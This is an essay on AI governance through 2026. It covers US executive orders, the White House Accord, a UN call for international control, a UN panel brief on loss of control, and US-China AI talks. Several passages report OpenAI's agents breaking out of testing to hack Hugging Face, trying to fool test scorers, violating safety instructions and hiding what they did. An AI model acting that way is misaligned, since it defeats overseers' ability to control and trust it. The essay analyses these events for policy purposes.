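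Under the draft, a developer could ask the government whether a new model was capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could give officials access to it for up to 90 days before release, so that they and selected companies could find and repair weaknesses in important computer systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying and codebreaking agency, would run classified tests. Taking part was voluntary, and the draft ruled out any compulsory licence. A senior official told Politico that all the companies had nonetheless agreed to abide by it.

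Sacks warned that a voluntary review could become compulsory, slow American companies down and let China take the lead. Trump similarly told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of the American lead. The Washington Post reported that Musk and Zuckerberg had also called to argue against signing. Musk denied this and said he still did not know what was in the order. Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards. One source said Trump "just hates regulation", so he may have needed little persuading.

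The objections to the draft had some merit. Ninety days is a long time in this industry. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, and the government's testers might not have had the staff to keep up. A company that took part would also have released its models later than one that did not. Officials could have favoured some businesses over others by helping to choose who got early access.

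Frazier and Rozenshtein concede all this and still think the order was worth signing. They argue that without it, the government would get access to models through back channels, on terms it made up case by case, and that after the first serious attack a panicking White House would write something much harsher. They also note that the opponents had defeated a voluntary scheme, so their real objection seemed to be to the government having any settled role.

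Some of Trump's own supporters were pushing the other way. Days before the cancelled ceremony, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 others in Trump's movement had urged him to make tests of advanced models compulsory.

### The slimmer order of 2 June

Trump changed his mind within two weeks. Senior aides persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely, two officials said in WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. He approved a revised version on the evening of Monday 1 June, the aides finished the wording the next morning, and he signed it that day in private, without the company heads. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text of what is now Executive Order 14409. Its main terms are these:

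- The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", on the basis of a classified test of their hacking abilities.
- Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government.
- Nothing in these provisions authorises a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for AI models.
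- The Treasury sets up a voluntary "clearinghouse" with industry to find flaws in software and distribute repairs.
- The Attorney General gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Just Security pointed out that the 30 days run before a model's release to trusted partners. Those partners may then have the model to themselves for as long as the developer likes, so the public could wait much longer than a month. WIRED and others had mistakenly reported that the 30 days run before the public release.

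BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compares the signed order with the May draft in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order cut the review period from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14, and formally added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials to be consulted. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war".

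Sacks presented the result as a success. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quotes him praising the order because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing scheme. The leaked draft had already contained that prohibition, so it was not a concession to him. He and his allies obtained 60 fewer days of access, which matters to a company in a hurry, but the order kept the structure that Bessent and Wiles had wanted.

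MacKenzie called the order an "immense shift" in the White House's tone. CSIS doubted that the order would change much in practice, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's centre test their models before release. Both assessments are fair. For the dispute over existential risk, though, the criterion for which models are "covered" matters more than the number of days. A model is covered only if it is good at hacking. One that deceived its operators but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme, so the order deals with loss of control only where it overlaps with cybersecurity.

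### Export controls and an unpublished rulebook

The administration soon restricted models without using the order. In the second week of June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls, which are legal restrictions on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. The controls barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and the company temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its model Sol at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies objected that officials were overreacting.

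Axios judged that the letter had in effect created a licensing regime, about a week after Trump signed an order disclaiming one. The letter was the kind of case-by-case intervention that Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted in May, and it was far stricter than anything in the May draft. The motive may not have been purely safety. Amazon had taken concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent, but Anthropic was also in a public quarrel with the Pentagon, and Hegseth was openly disdainful of the company.

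On 4 August, officials presented a handful of leading companies with the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, and the companies agreed to it. The administration did not publish the framework, and what is known about it comes mostly from people familiar with the discussions, whose accounts appear in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework apparently applies to closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a "national-security risk", but one of these people said that it does not clearly define either phrase. A mix of officials, rather than a single agency, would carry out the reviews. The framework seems to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

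One reported term, which goes further than the order did, would require the developer to keep a model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access while the government reviews it. Most proposals for regulating AI have focused on public release, but companies can use a model internally long before then. OpenAI's agents were partly running on an unreleased model when they broke into Hugging Face in July. A limit on internal use would therefore address some of the danger that Trump calls a hoax, if companies comply.

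Outsiders cannot check whether they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Critics of regulation objected too, including Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, who called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's. Smaller developers feared that customers would prefer government-approved models and that they might have no way to get their own approved.

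### The regulator that stalled

The companies' complaints about improvised decisions gave Bessent an argument for a more permanent system. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that in July Bessent was helping to develop a plan for an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body, funded by brokerage firms, that polices them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Wiles was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it.

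In the same week, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a similar proposal. He wanted a standards body under federal oversight, in which independent technical experts would examine frontier models. Industry would pay for it, because the government would struggle to afford the specialists and computing power. The body would work with government agencies and the national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Altman, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Musk praised the idea.

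Such a body could test models faster than a government agency and would give companies predictable rules. But the companies it judges would also fund it, and the largest would probably have the most influence over its standards. That risk is greater in AI than in brokerage because a few firms have most of the expertise.

Sacks opposed any new regulator. In July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled much more expensive American ones, he complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. In early September he told ministers from the G20, the group of large economies, that a "thicket of laws" already applied to AI. The administration was urging those ministers not to create AI regulators, although it had not yet decided whether to create one itself.

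By then the draft executive order for a self-regulatory body, which officials had circulated during the summer, had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The Journal reported in mid-September that Trump had decided against the regulator on the advice of Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang. Musk had welcomed Hassabis's version two months earlier, so either he changed his mind or he disliked how officials had changed it.

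This was a clearer defeat for Bessent and Wiles than the one in May, when they recovered most of their order within two weeks. The plan produced no official body. The idea that companies should jointly agree on safety standards survived, but without the planned federal supervision.

### The White House Accord

On Tuesday 29 September, Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House, then led them out to the driveway and took reporters' questions for about half an hour. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he posted online that night, is one page long. Seven people signed it: Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

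1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and how well aligned they are, during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they must also keep models from hacking or entering computer systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
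4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside evaluators, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it has no legal force. A company that ignored it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. On later legislation, the signatories said only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

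The Accord contains something for both Amodei and his opponents. It includes the outside evaluators he had asked for and a promise to work on common standards, but no limit on pace. It also declares every company responsible for developing "its own technology safely", which is close to Zuckerberg's and Huang's position. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, records that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", whereas Sacks announced that the companies were now "accepting responsibility". Amodei has put his hopes in the sentence about future laws, but it doesn't commit anyone to supporting one.

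The third layer could be the biggest improvement, because developers have mostly tested their own models. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can apparently choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine. The Accord does not require anyone to publish the results, so the public may never find out whether the auditor did a good job.

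On the day of the signing, while the executives were in Washington, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had people who saw the danger but could not get its executives to act, which is why the fourth layer might matter too. An independent board committee that received such warnings directly might have helped, though it would have done little good if it had deferred to the same executives.

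WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies already took some of the steps or had promised them earlier. Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the harm. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California was more favourable and thought the Accord tried to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety.

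Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from similar companies in July and September 2023. Trump removed Biden's binding requirement to share test results and now has a version of Biden's voluntary approach, while the models have become much more powerful. The firm also warns that the regular meetings could cause antitrust problems. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development, and a voluntary accord cannot exempt its signatories from competition law.

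### The "Super Intelligence Force"

When he announced the Accord, Trump talked about a board of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and a new official to lead AI policy. On 4 October he instead announced a "Super Intelligence Force", apparently the same body as the "AI Force" he had promised in September. Four officials lead it: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael from the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report is due about 1 February 2027. Before then they are supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

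Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross are missing from that list, as is Sacks. Michael belonged to the cautious camp in May, so at least one of the Force's leaders has worried about the misuse of AI. Ferguson brings some legal power because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and in principle he could treat a broken promise under the Accord as deception. But all four leaders have other demanding jobs, and the Force's task is to coordinate and advise, with the stated aim of keeping America in the lead.

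White House AI policy will also depend on honest technical advice. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be independent. In early November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. This could get test results to senior officials sooner, but it could also make testers hesitate to give bad news about a technology the president has promised to encourage.

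The Force met in November to discuss attacks by autonomous agents, the danger that the Hugging Face incident had exposed. Its members could treat such attacks as ordinary hacking and recommend better defences and more prosecutions. If they instead treat the attacks as failures of control, they will have to consider what companies should prove about a model before letting it act alone, and whether a voluntary promise is enough.

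## The call for international control at the United Nations

Eight days before Trump signed the White House Accord, leaders from 20 other countries called for an international institution for the most capable AI models, an idea he has rejected outright. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched the Call for Control on Monday 21 September 2026, as heads of government arrived in New York for the UN General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, which has fewer than 300 words, and names everyone who signed at the launch.

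The call has 22 signatories, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Several news reports, including dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, mistakenly counted 22 countries. The Finnish press release, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), has the right number. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

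None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) signed at the launch. Each of them can veto the only kind of UN decision that binds every country. Austria did not sign at the launch either, although the text stayed open to other leaders, and Britain later started an initiative of its own.

### What the signatories want

The leaders begin with the benefits of AI and then warn of "serious risks to safety and security". As evidence they cite AI systems that got round testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems, as happened at Hugging Face. They also cite scientists and executives who fear that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. They do not mention extinction. The warning is milder than the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which referred to "catastrophic" harm and which the United States and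 China both signed. The proposed remedy goes further, because the declaration did not propose an international institution.

The leaders ask companies to develop "transparent safety protocols", with mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluation. Only a law can make testing mandatory for a company, and the leaders do not promise to pass one. Their request that qualified evaluators get enough access to assess the risks is more practical. Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct the Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI let them read its agents' transcripts. Outsiders who can only type questions into a finished model would have learned very little about it.

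A test before release would not have prevented that incident, though, because the agents broke out during testing. The demand for independent evaluation could also be read to cover training and internal use, but the leaders do not say so explicitly.

Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". Sharing reports could be the most useful of these measures in the short term, since a failure that one laboratory puts down to bad luck may also have happened at others. The promise of expertise matters to countries such as Kenya, which might otherwise see AI safety as a reason for rich countries to keep the technology to themselves.

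The leaders wrote that UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI models cross certain thresholds of capability. Some reports made this sound tougher than it is. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, the institution would set binding standards, but the word "binding" does not appear in the leaders' text. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Revheim-Rafaelsen and Aas, 2026), published by the broadcaster NRK, reproduced a Norwegian summary in which the institution would summon states that cross the limits. The leaders wrote only that states should meet when someone crosses them. Whoever does so would usually be a company.

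The statement has large omissions. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it is not binding, does not create an agency and does not specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting. The statement also lacks a deadline, a budget and any penalty for a company that refuses to cooperate.

The leaders also do not ask for a pause or a slower pace. Støre came close, telling NRK that the most advanced models must develop at a speed that lets people keep control of them. Stubb described a choice between competing, cooperating and withdrawing, and said that cooperating was right. The Norwegian version of his statement gives the last option as "slowing development". Fewer leaders would probably have signed a demand to slow down.

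### The comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA, founded in 1957, publishes safety standards for nuclear plants and sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. The comparison fits Støre's argument the week before, in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), that governments would step in if the heads of three arms companies said they were losing control of what they made.

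An institution for AI would find each of its three tasks harder than the IAEA does.

The IAEA's safety standards are mostly advisory, and governments write them into their own laws. They rest on decades of knowledge about how reactors fail. AI researchers have no comparable test of whether a model will stay under control. They can measure how well it hacks, for instance, but it is much harder to measure what it would do with that skill when nobody is watching. A standard that requires a model to pass a test gives little assurance if the model can fool the scorer, as OpenAI's agents tried to do.

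Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a country would need to make a bomb, and its inspectors compare a government's records with their own measurements, seals and cameras. The closest equivalent in AI is the specialised chip. Few companies make the best ones, and the data centres that hold thousands of them are hard to hide. Inspectors could therefore estimate how much computing power a country has, but not what it is being used for. Developers also keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, so a limit on computing power would have to be lowered repeatedly to keep the same effect. Finally, a finished model is a set of files, so unlike plutonium it can be copied, or retrained the day after the inspectors leave.

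The IAEA's board can report a country to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in February 2006, three and a half years after an opposition group revealed the country's secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Over the same length of time, the software tasks that AI agents can handle would grow 64-fold, even at the slower of the growth rates that the UN's scientific panel gave in July. An institution for AI would have to agree in advance on its thresholds and on what states must do once a model crosses one, because there would be no time to negotiate afterwards.

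Nuclear and AI inspection also differ politically. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to build a bomb, while the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons and choose which of their civilian sites to open. The system was designed to stop more countries from getting a dangerous technology. With frontier AI, the countries that most need inspecting are those already in the lead, but an exact copy of the IAEA would inspect places such as Kenya and Finland and leave out California.

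The comparison with the IAEA gives some support to those who want an AI institution. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the agency at the height of the Cold War, so rivals can agree to inspections when both fear the alternative. But the process was slow. President Eisenhower proposed an agency in 1953, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave inspectors most of their reach, took effect only in 1970.

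There is also a case against relying so heavily on one institution. Wyckoff (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argued that only networks of governments, standards bodies, companies and civil society can keep up with AI, and that these networks should be expanded rather than consolidated. This approach works well for standards and incident reports but less well for verification, because a loose network has no inspectors and no right to enter a building. The signatories leave the choice open by asking UN members both to build on existing mechanisms and to explore a new institution.

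### The scientific panel's brief on loss of control

On the day of the launch, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face incident. The General Assembly set up the Panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The UN does not review or approve their findings. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the Panel.

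The experts define loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. In a press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it:

- a misaligned goal
- the capability to pursue it
- an environment that allows it

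He said that all three had come together over the summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". A laboratory was testing the agents at the time, but the computers they broke into were real.

The brief distinguishes between two kinds of failure, in a passage that Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes. An ordinary AI system gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands the request, and a more competent system will make fewer such mistakes. A misaligned agent takes many coordinated steps towards a goal its users do not want, and greater competence can make matters worse because the agent pursues that goal more effectively. General progress in AI has fixed many of the errors that chatbots used to make, but it won't solve misalignment by itself.

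The Panel draws two lessons from the incident. The "immediate lesson" is that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. Its network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed, but a company can fix all of these. The graver concern is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, today's safeguards may not work against agents that understand them and plan around them. The press release concludes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which became the headline.

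The experts are much more careful about likelihood than that headline. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a summary on its website, does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing. The Panel also refuses to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable, and notes that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. It is therefore wrong to cite the Panel for the claim that AI will probably escape human control or for the claim that the danger is a hoax.

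The brief has limits as evidence. The experts relied on the two companies' disclosures, the investigation by Wijk and colleagues and earlier research, so they mostly interpret facts already known. They published the brief as an "advance unedited version" in time for the leaders' meeting. They make no recommendations, but they describe methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could adapt, such as incident reporting and layered safeguards.

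Three members also tried to calm the debate that day. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, called investing in fear "not that helpful" when asked about Jacob Coxon's warning. Ressa complained that people talk as if AI will either kill everyone or not matter at all. Bengio wanted the debate to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, because experts still disagree about the extrapolations. He added that anyone who escalates their rhetoric should expect the other side to do the same.

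### Guterres and "responsible pacing"

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed both the Call for Control and the brief within hours. Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026) reports that he had already listed runaway AI among "three existential threats" on 16 September. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes him warning in the same remarks that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety".

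On 22 September, António Guterres gave his last address to the General Assembly as secretary-general before his term ends on 31 December. He asked leaders to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI" and to work towards a "multilateral AI risk management framework" with credible and independent oversight (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*). He wanted the countries that lead in AI to share information about new risks, cooperate on testing and develop common safeguards.

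Guterres asked for the conditions that would make "responsible pacing" possible, much as the employees of AI companies had done in their July petition, but he did not ask for a slowdown. Those conditions would include ways to check that a rival is also holding back. The phrase still goes further than the Call for Control, which makes no request about speed. It also puts the UN's most senior official closer to Dario Amodei's position than to that of most governments.

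Guterres compared the task to the Cold War, when rival powers set up channels to avoid misunderstandings and prevent a catastrophe. His comparison suits the near future better than Støre's, because a hotline or an agreement to report accidents does not need inspectors. Two governments that distrust each other can set up either in months, and it would still be useful if talks about an institution failed.

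Nearly 130 leaders came to New York, but Xi Jinping and the leaders of India, Germany and South Africa stayed away, although the German and South African leaders had signed the Call for Control. France was missing from the list, but *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron, like Stubb, pressed in New York for stronger controls. France's absence at the launch was therefore not a sign that Macron shared Trump's view.

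### The company heads at the Security Council

On Wednesday 23 September, three company heads briefed the Security Council. Aguirre's account names them as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, so the Council heard from both the company whose agents had carried out the attack and the company attacked. The three executives called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The Council had first discussed AI in 2023, when China warned that the technology should not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it for censorship.

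The three men asked for much of what the Call's signatories want from companies and governments. This agreement makes a deal on testing and disclosure more likely. It may also mean that the companies would have to change little, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let outside evaluators in. The Council's permanent members were divided when it took up the subject, and the American representative that day, Michael Kratsios, argued against new international structures.

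### What the leaders are afraid of

People who demand control of AI do not all fear the same thing. Staff at AI companies have said publicly that it could kill everyone, but few of the leaders in New York described the danger that way. Guterres came closest when he spoke of "existential threats". His list also included inequality, which nobody expects to cause human extinction, so he was using "existential" more loosely than AI researchers do. The Finnish press release repeated his list, but the text that the leaders signed contains nothing comparable.

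Støre and Stubb were mainly concerned with security and human control. Støre called AI a potentially significant security risk and said people must stop anyone from using it to do great harm. Stubb wanted people to remain in control. Both cited a cyberattack that had already happened as evidence.

In his General Assembly speech, Guterres talked at least as much about power and weapons. ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* quotes him as saying that the new power of data, computing and algorithms is "highly-concentrated", and that the danger is "technology without accountability" rather than technology itself. He wanted to keep children from becoming test subjects for unregulated systems and to ban "killer robots", meaning weapons that choose whom to kill. Such a weapon can obey its commander perfectly, so a ban would not address loss of control. The scientific panel's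 mandate does not help here either, because it covers only non-military AI.

These differences mattered little in September, since independent testing appeals to people with any of these fears, but they will matter once control becomes expensive. A government that worries about hacking may be satisfied with better defences and faster incident reports. One that believes there is a 10% chance of extinction ought to be willing to give up much economic growth, and no signatory has offered to do that.

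### The critics

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has campaigned against extreme risks from technology since 2014, thought the leaders had asked for too little. Anthony Aguirre, its president, called the week's speeches inspiring but said every country must immediately do four things:

- make AI companies obtain a licence, both before developing a model and before releasing it, by guaranteeing that it is controllable and safe
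- hold the companies liable for harm, and their executives criminally liable if the harm is significant
- halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement
- exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements from the national market

This list fills most of the gaps in the Call for Control, and countries could act on some of it without waiting for a treaty. But the licence would be stricter than the word suggests. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic admits that his company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so no honest developer could guarantee that such a system would be safe. The licence would in effect ban the most ambitious projects until research makes that guarantee possible. That may be the right policy if the risk is as high as Hubinger believes.

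Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, disagreed with the diagnosis. In a news agency report carried by cash.ch, he said politicians are losing control of the companies that make the technology, rather than of the technology itself. A global agreement would take years to negotiate, he said, and the companies could carry on undisturbed until then. He argued that the EU and the American government could act today by enforcing European law and the laws against computer attacks, and that the threat of prison or fines in the billions would quickly end the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

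Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who concentrate on what the agents did, rather than on how managers set up the tests, risk making OpenAI's defence for it. Their warning is reasonable, since OpenAI gave its agents tasks that had no solution and did not isolate them properly, and the Panel's own "immediate lesson" concerns this sort of negligence. By November, officials were already trying to use existing law, with investigations by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general.

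But Spielkamp expects too much of the law. Laws against computer attacks generally require that someone meant to break in, and nobody at OpenAI did. Liability for negligence is more promising, and fear of it would probably have led to better isolation. But it works only if careful companies know how to control their agents. If the Panel is right that training can produce agents that deceive their makers, a company could do its best and still fail. Governments can enforce these laws now and still negotiate a treaty.

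The most obvious objection to the Call for Control is that it has no force without the United States and China, where the leading developers are. NRK asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what such an appeal changes. He largely conceded the point, but said Norway had little choice except to use every diplomatic and political means it has, because a few companies in a few countries control the most advanced research. Stubb's answer is cooperation, and he and Støre have encouraged more countries to join.

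Cooperation has produced limited results since then. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that Finland joined other governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies in a declaration in Paris on 9 November. The signatories pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Companies can therefore sign up to parts of the programme even if their governments do not.

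The signatories also have more leverage than they have used. Together they represent hundreds of millions of well-off customers, and they could require independent testing of any model sold in their markets, which would affect American and Chinese companies alike. But they would need the cooperation of Washington and Beijing to inspect a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia, or to stop a company from running a dangerous model that it never puts on sale.

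## China's position and its talks with the United States

President Xi Jinping sounds much closer to the leaders behind the Call for Control than Trump does. He has repeatedly told Trump that AI must stay under human control. But China did not sign the Call, and Xi did not propose a specific limit on what companies may build in his talks with Trump. He has focused on a new organisation in Shanghai and direct talks with Washington. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

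### What Chinese leaders say about AI risk

In talks with Trump at the White House on 24 September, Xi said that China and the United States may compete in AI but "may cooperate even more", and that they should not guard against each other, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He wanted them to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, and insisted that people keep control of it. When the two men met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and again called for human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

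Neither official summary mentions extinction or superintelligence, and "human control" is vague. It could mean preventing AI from acting beyond people's control, as researchers use the idea, or it could mean that officials should decide what AI is used for. Chinese experts have been more explicit in technical documents. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warns that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. The second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Chinese officials therefore take the risk seriously enough to include it in a national framework, but the framework is only guidance.

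Chinese leaders talk at least as much about who will dominate. After the September visit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters that a fair relationship meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He was describing relations in general, but the phrase contradicts Trump's "Whoever wins AI, wins." In July, Reuters described a speech by Xi in Shanghai as a pitch for China to lead a new global AI order and challenge American dominance. China has an obvious interest in this argument. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Many poorer countries have the same complaint, and theirs deserves more sympathy.

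### The Shanghai organisation and the Call for Control

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and Xi promoted it that autumn at the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific Rim economies. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. Chinese officials describe the organisation, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai, as a platform for cooperation on innovation, whereas the signatories of the Call for Control want an institution that can set safety standards and enable verification. China's planning agency published an action plan at the same July conference. It covers eight areas, including computing power, and only one of them is security governance.

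This emphasis should appeal to governments that worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. The United States is also recruiting partners through its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supplies of chips and rare earths and had 24 signatories by the end of June.

China's absence from the Call is a little surprising, because the two positions overlap. On 28 September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Beijing wanted the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Chinese officials' words and actions suggest some possible motives, though none is certain. Beijing has its own organisation to promote. It also insists on respect for each country's political system, which is hard to reconcile with letting independent evaluators into its companies. The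 timing may also have mattered, because Finland and Norway launched the Call two days before Xi began a state visit during which he was due to discuss AI with Trump in person.

### Rules at home and the push to deploy

In some respects China regulates AI more strictly than the United States does. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must keep its output in line with "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content.

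These rules mostly concern AI output shown to the public. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A Chinese company running a similar test would fall outside those rules, although it would still have to obey cybersecurity laws. A rule that matched Xi's words would require developers to show they can control a model before letting it act alone, even inside the company.

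China's government wants AI used almost everywhere. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70% adoption for smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Using AI widely is compatible with keeping it under control, but people have less time to overrule a machine when it has to act faster.

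### From New York to the White House

In Beijing in May, Xi and Trump discussed working together on AI. On Sunday 20 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. KBC reports in *US and China discuss AI safety plan ahead of Trump-Xi summit* that Bessent told reporters it was very important for the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". Stanciuc (2026) noted the next day, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, that the talks on the proposal did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet accepted it.

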